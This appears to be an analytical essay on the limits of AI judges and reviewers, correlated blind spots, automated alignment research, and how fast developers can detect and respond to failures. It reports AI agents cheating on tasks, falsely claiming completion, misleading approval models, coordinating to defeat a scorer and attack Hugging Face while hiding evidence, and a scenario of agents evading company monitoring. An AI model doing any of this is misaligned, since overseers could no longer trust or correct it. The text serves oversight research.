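Doubling the number of checks from four to eight, or making each check better at finding visible failures, gains almost nothing in the last column. A fifth check that found a third of the invisible failures and nothing else would catch only 10% of all failures, so it would look poor if a team tested it alone. But it would raise the total caught from about 70% to about 80%. A team choosing another check should therefore test it on failures that the existing checks missed.

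Comparing two checks' findings will not reveal a blind spot they share. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping twice, multiplying the sizes of the two catches and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. A team could do the same with two checks that each find 50 of 100 failures. If the checks are independent, about 25 failures will be on both lists, and the estimate will be correct at 50 × 50 / 25 = 100. If 30 failures are invisible to both checks, and the checks are independent on the other 70, about 36 will be on both lists and the estimate will be about 70. The team will have found 64 failures and will think that about 6 remain, when 36 do.

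Adding checks also increases false alarms. If four independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of good outputs, together they will flag about 19% of them.

Planted errors can expose a shared blind spot because the tester knows which errors every check missed. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A checklist of what each paper has to report might catch some of these, just as Ghafouri's rule-based checker caught every skipped laboratory check. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so nobody knows how many a human reader would have to check to get the 22 extra catches.

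### Eight AI reviewers and three human ones

An obvious way to make AI checks differ is to use models from different developers. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, using up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. They had the original human reviews and decisions for these submissions.

Each model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But a panel of all eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. Even when pooled, the models' reviews left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

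A standard formula shows why correlation does so much damage. Suppose n reviewers' scores have errors of the same size, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Their average score is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scores. To take two illustrative values, eight reviewers are worth 4.7 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, and 2.6 if ρ is 0.3. At 0.3, even an unlimited number of reviewers would be worth only 1/0.3, or 3.3.

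When the models conferred, their scores moved closer together through rebuttal, discussion and the final decision, but the shared errors remained. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the reviewers had missed, and discouraging conformity. None made the reviewers independent while also improving the panel's scores.

Nine AI adjudicators also read the reviews and decided whether to accept each paper. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. Some of this difference is expected because the conferences had used those human reviews to decide. But even 5.8% is far too high for independent errors, since nine independent adjudicators, each wrong a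 quarter of the time, would all be wrong together on about four papers in a million.

The study measures agreement with people, who may be wrong themselves, and its main count of missed weaknesses ignores problems that only the models noticed. Individual AI reviews may well be better than human ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. This is compatible with the panel result, since a second AI review can be excellent and still add little to the first.

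Human reviewers rarely repeat each other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined 19,901 pairs of comments by different human reviewers, and only 0.5% of the pairs made the same criticism of the same point with the same evidence. (Low overlap isn't proof of quality, because arbitrary comments would rarely coincide either.)

If several AI reviewers share a weakness, someone can exploit it in all of them at once. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that asking a language model to rewrite a paper could significantly raise the paper's scores from AI reviewers. A model trained on scores from a panel of AI judges might learn a similar trick.

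A panel of AI judges is worth having, but a team should not count each judge as a separate safeguard, because the judges may share blind spots. Checks are less likely to share blind spots when they use different evidence or methods, for example when one reads a program and another runs it.

### The case that safety research could fail every check

Shared blind spots would matter most if AI agents did the safety research that developers use to decide whether to release a model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment of the next model, even if none of the research agents is scheming. They worry mainly about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how well an honesty test predicts a model's behaviour when it could do serious harm.

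They argue in part that training for human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose an agent's work contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Suppose also that each training round reduces each kind of error by the share reviewers catch.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share that reviewers catch | Errors that get through |
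|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 82% | 18 |
| After one round | 9 | 9 | 50% | 9 |
| After two rounds | 0.9 | 8.1 | 18% | 7.4 |

After training, the agent in this example makes far fewer errors, and fewer get past review. But the reviewers now catch only 18% of the remaining errors, so a clean review is no longer good evidence that the work is sound.

Training would have to do more than this to make the research worse. It might teach the agent to present wrong conclusions more persuasively, which would add subtle errors. Or the agent might produce so much research that more errors get through in total. With ten times as much work, 74 errors would get through after two rounds, compared with 18 before training. Bowkis and colleagues warn of both possibilities. They also expect agents to make mistakes that human reviewers would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py",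 which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

The same pressure affects any check that measures what training rewards, as the A/B test of GPT-4o did. A team should therefore keep at least one check out of training.

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that a safety assessment can be wrong even when each study behind it is sound. They imagine ten papers that all provide evidence against scheming but rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Suppose a model that isn't scheming would pass all ten tests, while a scheming model would have a 50% chance of passing each. Someone who initially put the probability of scheming at 50% would lower it to about 0.1% after ten independent passes.

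Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass all ten tests. Its overall chance of passing is then 0.9/1,024 + 0.1, or about 10.1%. The probability of scheming after ten passes is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%, more than 90 times the earlier figure. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would barely reduce that 9%.

Papers can share weaknesses because the same model wrote them, because their human reviewers have the same biases, or because they use the same methods. Some of these connections are hard to find, and they can change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed models could not do this would become unreliable at once. To make the evidence easier to assess, a developer could ask an agent to choose a few key papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

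In most sciences, later work corrects errors like these. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research lacks a safe way to learn from such mistakes, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

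Their evidence from current models is weaker than their argument. They cite Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5, which falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. These figures show that models misbehave on hard tasks, but researchers could measure the rates only because they detected the misbehaviour.

### The case for automating checkable research first

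Carlsmith described many of the same difficulties a year earlier and was more hopeful. In his plan, developers would first automate the safety research that experiments or formal proofs can check, then use the extra labour to improve how they evaluate the rest. The automated researchers could, for example, work on detecting scheming, understanding what happens inside models, and predicting how training will affect behaviour in new situations. They would need to match top human experts but would not have to be superintelligent.

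Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. People trust a colleague's work partly because they have reason to think the colleague is trying to get it right. Carlsmith concedes that evidence of this kind of intent is harder to get for an AI system. But where it is available, a check that uses it is likely to have different blind spots from another reading of the same paper. He also concedes that scheming models might sabotage the research, and that developers might not give it enough time or money.

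The plan depends on progress in checkable research leading to better evaluation of everything else. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it will. Cotton-Barratt groups the design of benchmarks and metrics with conceptual research, and expects that developers could automate experiments without also automating conceptual research. If so, having many automated experimenters would not be enough for developers to work out what to measure. Bowkis and colleagues add that when people can't recognise a right answer, they can't directly measure whether a method that worked on easier tasks still works.

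Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more optimistic still. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that models released late in 2025 behaved much better than those from earlier that year, and that simple additions to training had reduced one type of harmful agent behaviour to roughly zero. He also thinks the task is easier than it sounds, because "our job is not to align superintelligence directly". In his view, people need to build a model that is as good as they are at safety research and more trustworthy, and they will still be able to read and understand its work. If the model has poor research judgement, they can let it try many ideas, pick the interesting results and have models replicate them.

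Leike's evidence of progress comes mainly from automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour and an AI judge scores the conversation. He calls these audits very imperfect but the best measure available. A blind spot in the judge could make the improvement look larger than it is, although he also cites other tests and users' impressions. Similarly, replication can rule out lucky results but can't correct an assumption that every replication shares.

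He also admits that his team made little progress on hard tasks without clear standards, despite working on them for much of 2025, and doesn't know why. A commenter on the post points out that judgements without clear standards occur throughout research, including in routine decisions about what to plot and which patterns to report, so they would be hard to separate out for checking.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, is less optimistic. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but does not give any single current approach more than a 50% chance of controlling superintelligence. He too hopes AI systems will find the solution.

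### A trial with automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) tested the checkable part of this plan on ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the problem out of a small open model. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions.

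The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents. They also used Petri, an automated audit in which a model generates scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. The table shows how well the agents' best methods performed.

| Check | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks the agents worked on | Closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score | The agents were trying to raise these scores |
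| Hidden benchmark | Better than the untrained model on all ten problems | Sometimes a different part of a benchmark the agents had worked on |
| Petri audits | Better on almost every problem and length of conversation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged the audits |
| Larger models | Gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | These models were still small |
| Comparison with people | Beat the best human idea on all seven problems compared | The people could not test and revise their ideas |

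These results are good evidence that the agents found real improvements, because the agents were not optimising for the hidden benchmark or the audits, and the audits used new scenarios. In the same study, methods that agents developed against only one benchmark did not generalise, which is why varied checks matter.

The comparison with people is less informative because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat it as a direct comparison.

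One check missed a probable side effect. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their instruction-following test could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores on that test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and all ten passed. Chance could explain any one of these drops but is unlikely to explain all ten, even allowing for the shared questions and, in some cases, the shared model. Testing the ten results together would have been more sensitive than testing each separately.

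The agents' ideas were also very similar. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed the same approach from a 2023 paper. The agents shared a survey of earlier research and could read each other's results, so agents working separately might have produced more varied ideas. Still, Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of correlation. When the researchers accepted only ideas that an AI judge considered novel, the best method did much better in the Petri audits on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

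Monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, and none of these became a reported method. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the model that approved its plans. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. The agents often described what they were doing in their reasoning, and one called resubmission "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

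The true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases of cheating, so its blind spots could have affected all three steps. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Planted cheats and a review by another developer's model would help show how many cheats the monitors miss.

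In a smaller experiment, a weaker model helped train a stronger one, as would happen if each generation of AI worked on the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was directly optimizing the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

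### The premise each side needs

The argument by Bowkis and colleagues depends most on the assumption that no check before release would expose the errors that matter. If even one reliable test could detect a scheming model, ten flawed papers would do much less harm. The Anthropic trial doesn't settle whether the assumption is true, because it covered only problems that researchers already knew how to measure. The experiment by Shenoy and colleagues gives the assumption some support, since auditors with AI help could barely tell sabotaged research from honest research. But that experiment tested deliberate sabotage, and Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with unintentional mistakes.

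Carlsmith's plan depends most on evaluation methods that work on checkable research also working on research that can't be checked. The trial supports the first stage of the plan, in which agents make progress on problems with clear measurements. It provides almost no evidence about the second stage, and Leike reports a lack of progress on harder tasks, which is a reason for concern. The plan also requires that the early AI researchers are not scheming, or that people can get honest work from them even if they are.

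Leike's argument relies most on people being able to understand and check the work of a human-level AI researcher. This seems plausible for a single paper, but much less so for everything that thousands of agents might write, given that METR's investigators could not read everything their own agents wrote about a single incident.

Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would test some of these premises. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would try to find them with AI help. The experiment could measure how many errors each review method missed and how many every method missed. It should include errors that affect several papers at once, such as a shared mistaken assumption, because checking each paper separately could miss them. It should also include honest mistakes from real research.

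## Whether there is time to act

A team can discover that an AI judge is failing and still be too late. After the discovery, people have to confirm the failure, decide what to do and repair the damage. They are in time only if

detection lag + time to confirm + time to decide + time to repair < time to the deadline

The time to act starts with the judge's first wrong verdict and ends when the failure does serious harm or the judge helps to build its own successor, whichever comes first. The second deadline matters because repairing a judge does not repair a model it has already helped to train or approve. OpenAI missed this kind of deadline with its models' goblin habit, because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone traced the habit to a reward.

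### Sixty days of spot checks

If a team checks 50 outputs a day, drawn at random from those the judge has passed, and 0.1% of the passed outputs are misses, the team will need 1,000 checks on average to find its first miss, which takes 20 days. For a 95% chance of finding one, it needs 2,995 checks, or 60 days.

One deadline to compare this with is the legal waiting period that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). It would start when a developer builds a much more capable model and last perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which the developer could not use the model to make future models more capable. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) notes that Anthropic has also committed to try a 14-day wait voluntarily.

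If confirming, deciding and repairing take three weeks in total, the team has to find the miss at least three weeks before the wait ends.

| Waiting period | Days left for finding a miss | Chance of finding one in time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | None | 0% |
| 60 days | 39 | 86% |
| 90 days | 69 | 97% |

The proposed wait would usually be long enough to find an error this common. If only one in 10,000 passed outputs were a miss, the wait would be far too short, because the team would need about 600 days for a 95% chance of finding one.

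One miss may not justify action either, since even a good judge makes occasional mistakes. A team that acts only after three misses will wait 60 days on average, and needs 126 days for a 95% chance of finding three. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the wait. To have a 95% chance of finding one miss within 14 days, the team would have to make 214 checks a day. At 20 minutes per check, that is full-time work for about nine people, compared with two for the original 50 checks a day.

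The team can run tests with planted errors in a day, so it makes sense to finish those before the wait begins and use the wait to look for errors that nobody thought to plant.

The waiting period might not cover every use of a judge. Supplying rewards in a training run clearly helps make the next model more capable, but reviewing the safety evidence for that model arguably doesn't, so a developer might be free to use a judge for safety reviews from the first day. A lawmaker who wanted the wait to protect against faulty judges would have to include safety reviews explicitly.

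### How long two real failures lasted

The table shows how quickly OpenAI responded to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o and to the Hugging Face attack. The days in brackets count from the date each failure first affected people outside the company.

| Case | Effects outside OpenAI began | OpenAI recognised the problem | OpenAI acted to stop it | Detailed report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, 2025 | 24 April | 27 April (3 days) | Restored the old version by about 29 April (5 days) | OpenAI, 2 May (8 days) |
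| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | 11 July | 20–21 July (9–10 days) | Began stopping the tests on 19 July (8 days) | METR, 26 August (46 days) |

OpenAI could end the sycophancy quickly because users noticed it and an earlier version was ready to restore. The Hugging Face attack was already over when OpenAI began stopping the tests. METR found that activity on the agents' message board had fallen sharply by the end of 13 July. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on the 12th, and the investigators do not know why.

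These counts make the response look faster than it was, because both failures started earlier. The new reward had shaped GPT-4o during training, before any user saw the result. Agents had been leaving messages for one another since mid-May, about nine weeks before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack.

Once the July tests were under way, anyone trying to prevent the attack had less than three days. The first message appeared on the main board on the evening of 8 July, over 50 agents found the board within a few hours, and the attack began on the 11th. In that time, a team checking 50 cases a day would have had about a 14% chance of finding something that happens once in 1,000 cases.

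But this misconduct was not rare. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board. If the total was 20,000, a random sample of 50 transcripts had a 95% chance of including at least one agent that used it. The transcripts were extremely long, so reading 50 in a day would have required AI help. The reader would still have had to understand what the messages meant, which OpenAI staff had failed to do in May.

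### How fast the models are changing

The faster models improve, the more a given delay matters. METR tracks progress by models' time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that METR expects the model to have a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Most of the tasks involve software, and a program can check the results.

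Estimates of how fast time horizons grow vary with the period. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a doubling time of a little over six months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, and *Over eight months of progress in two* gives roughly three months since 2024. At those rates, the length of the longest tasks that models can handle grows by about 25% to 60% during 60 days of spot checks.

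Cotra forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them.

METR has had trouble keeping up with new models. Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. By May 2026, METR considered its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and it had none for some recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A judge's deadline based on the latest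 published estimate may therefore be too late.

New models also arrive in about the time a slow spot check takes to find its first error. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and announced Claude Mythos Preview 61 days after Opus 4.6. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from a graph that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on a general measure of capability, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Anthropic estimates that progress was between 1.86 and 4.28 times as fast as before, which would mean between four and nine months of progress in two. Even the low estimate is a substantial jump between one model and the next.

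AI itself may be causing some of this acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study of Anthropic that METR conducted between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The twofold estimate depends heavily on the method. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

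Progress is slower on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

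These weaknesses give people more time before models can build their successors without help. But they also limit what AI auditors can do, because auditing a judge often means designing a good test or weighing an argument. A model can also do serious harm without good research judgement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mainly needed hacking skills, which developers can train with automatic checks.

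### What slowing down would buy

Lifland used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the effect of several proposals. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. They are also based on a wait that starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities.

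Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its latest model by at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wants to use the time to improve security and alignment, and will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. In Lifland's model, the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research would continue, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

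For someone checking a judge, though, the time available to check each new model matters more than the total delay to advanced AI. A 60-day wait gives the team 60 days to look for errors in every new model, even if it postpones full automation by only two months in total. The six-week training delay helps in the same way if people spend it testing the judges that will score the new model. If those judges are first used when training starts, the delay provides no evidence about how they perform in real use.

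Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time people need. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland doubts that a year or two will be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an agreement with China. Sixty days may be enough to find a common error in a judge, but it is very little time to invent a way of judging work that nobody yet knows how to evaluate.

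### Whether there will be another clear warning

A warning shot is a failure serious enough to alarm people but not serious enough to be irreversible. Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case, argued in August 2026 that the attack might be the last clear one. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Six months earlier, the typical known case of reward hacking involved one agent that edited a test or read an answer file. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together for days on ways to defeat a scorer and hide the evidence.
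2. Another increase of that size in scale, cooperation and deception could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, running on the company's own computers. Cotra expected models to be capable of this within about six months.
3. The agents could then interfere with security and monitoring, and recruit newer models as the company built them.
4. The agents in July were trying to fool an automated scorer. Agents that were trying to fool people might leave far fewer signs.

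The third step is the most serious for anyone relying on an AI judge. If agents can alter what a judge sees or reports, its failures may go undetected indefinitely, and more spot checks of its recorded verdicts may find nothing wrong.

The argument is weakest where it generalizes from one incident. Better isolation, or the safeguards OpenAI uses for customers, might have prevented the episode. If so, it was partly evidence about OpenAI's precautions as well as about where models are heading. A model able to set up a hidden operation also might not try to, or might fail to keep it running while people look for it. But the argument does not need all four steps to be certain, because waiting for a second clear warning is a bad plan if one is even moderately unlikely to come.

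One reply from optimists is that capabilities usually improve in small steps, so a dangerous failure will first appear in a mild form while people can still fix it. The messages that OpenAI's agents left during training partly support this. They were a mild early sign, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not understand them. The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is also evidence that the steps are not always small.

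Another reply is that AI also speeds up auditing. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR describes how AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR added that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work. A year later, the Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI and gave the company a first report within about a week of arriving. But faster reading could not make up for the transcripts they did not receive until mid-August.

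The steps people carry out will limit the benefit of faster auditing. In the earlier example, finding the first miss takes an average of 20 days, and the response takes another 21. If AI made the search ten times as fast, the total would fall from 41 days to 23. Making the search a hundred times as fast would save less than two more days. To save more time, the team would have to shorten the decision and the repair, for instance by keeping an earlier version of the judge ready to use.

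Staged release, which gives a new model to a small group first, reduces the harm done during the detection lag. If only 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had received the sycophantic GPT-4o at first, it would have affected about 5 million people over the same five days, still enough to generate complaints. But users in OpenAI's A/B test had liked the update, so a small first stage helps only if someone asks the right questions during it. OpenAI later said it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase to get direct feedback from willing users.

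Staged release would not have helped against the Hugging Face attack, because it happened during a test inside OpenAI. A developer can apply the same idea internally by first giving a new model access to a few tools and systems, then adding more as checks find no problems. An AI judge could likewise start by giving advisory verdicts that people confirm, before its scores are used directly in training.

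### Who can stop a release

A finding stops a release only if it reaches someone with the power and a reason to stop it. Inside a company, this is usually a manager. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite testers' unease and later called that decision "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. The promise is useful because it settles in advance that such evidence can block a launch, though managers still have to decide how much unease is enough to do so.

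Outside evaluators can make a finding harder to ignore. Amodei wants the law to require every leading AI company to admit embedded evaluators with roughly an employee's access, who could check whether safety practices work as described. Anthropic has already begun working with some. The evaluators' influence depends partly on what they are allowed to publish.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how restrictive this can be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted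 access to internal systems or unreleased models. Outside readers therefore cannot fully check the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

OpenAI imposed similar terms on the Hugging Face investigation. It could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work. It also limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. Except where the report notes otherwise, METR found that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

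The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They acknowledge that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to return will always face some pressure of this kind, which is an argument for making access a legal requirement.

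Publication can also be slow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers models that Anthropic had on 15 July, but it appeared 113 days later, on 5 November. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic may have heard these criticisms before the public did, but a regulator or customer who relied on the published reviews would have learned of them too late to act within a 90-day wait.

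Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous deployments, with fines tied to global revenue. This went beyond existing law and the bills then before Congress. Amodei's November proposal goes further by covering training and use inside the company, where a judge can cause harm before any release.

Evaluating models before release gives time to act only if the agency responsible has enough authority and staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed US framework that would require CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate new models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. If each of the roughly five leading developers the institute counts released a model every two months, CAISI would have 30 evaluations a year. A team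 that needs four weeks for each could complete 13, so CAISI would need at least three teams to keep models from being released without a completed evaluation.

### When a warning is ambiguous or expensive

Most warnings are less clear than an intrusion into another company's computers. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The threshold is meant to mark when to act, but it cannot settle that question alone if two careful groups disagree about whether the same models have crossed it. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence in its wider assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

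Warnings from employees can also be ambiguous when they don't identify which judge or model is failing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who believe that the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. People inside the companies may know things that no benchmark measures, as OpenAI's expert testers did in 2025. But a general fear is a better reason to start an investigation than to choose a particular repair.

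Lifland expects contested decisions about blocking models to be unavoidable, given how little anyone knows about measuring these risks, but still prefers that governments make them. A company might decide differently from the public because it would bear only part of the harm. Suppose that a delay would cost a developer $100 million, and that ignoring a real problem would cost the world $10 billion. The delay is worthwhile if the chance that the problem is real is above 1%. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, the delay is in its own interest only when that chance is above 10%. If a flag is right one time in eleven, as in the earlier example of rare failures, the developer would do better financially by continuing, even though the public would want it to stop.

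Competition makes it harder for a developer to stop. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Anthropic delayed without a specific incident to justify it, which is some evidence that a company can act on a general concern, but weak evidence of what would happen if an ambiguous finding threatened a model that was ready to sell.

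The default therefore matters a great deal when nobody can resolve the doubt in time. The framework that the institute criticised lets the model go ahead, while Amodei's waiting period requires the developer to hold it back, and a qualified agency could make the wait substantially longer. A team can choose the cautious default for its own judge by agreeing beforehand to stop using the judge in training after, say, three misses of the same kind, until a named person has cleared it. The team then makes the hardest decision before it has a deadline to meet or a finished model waiting for release.
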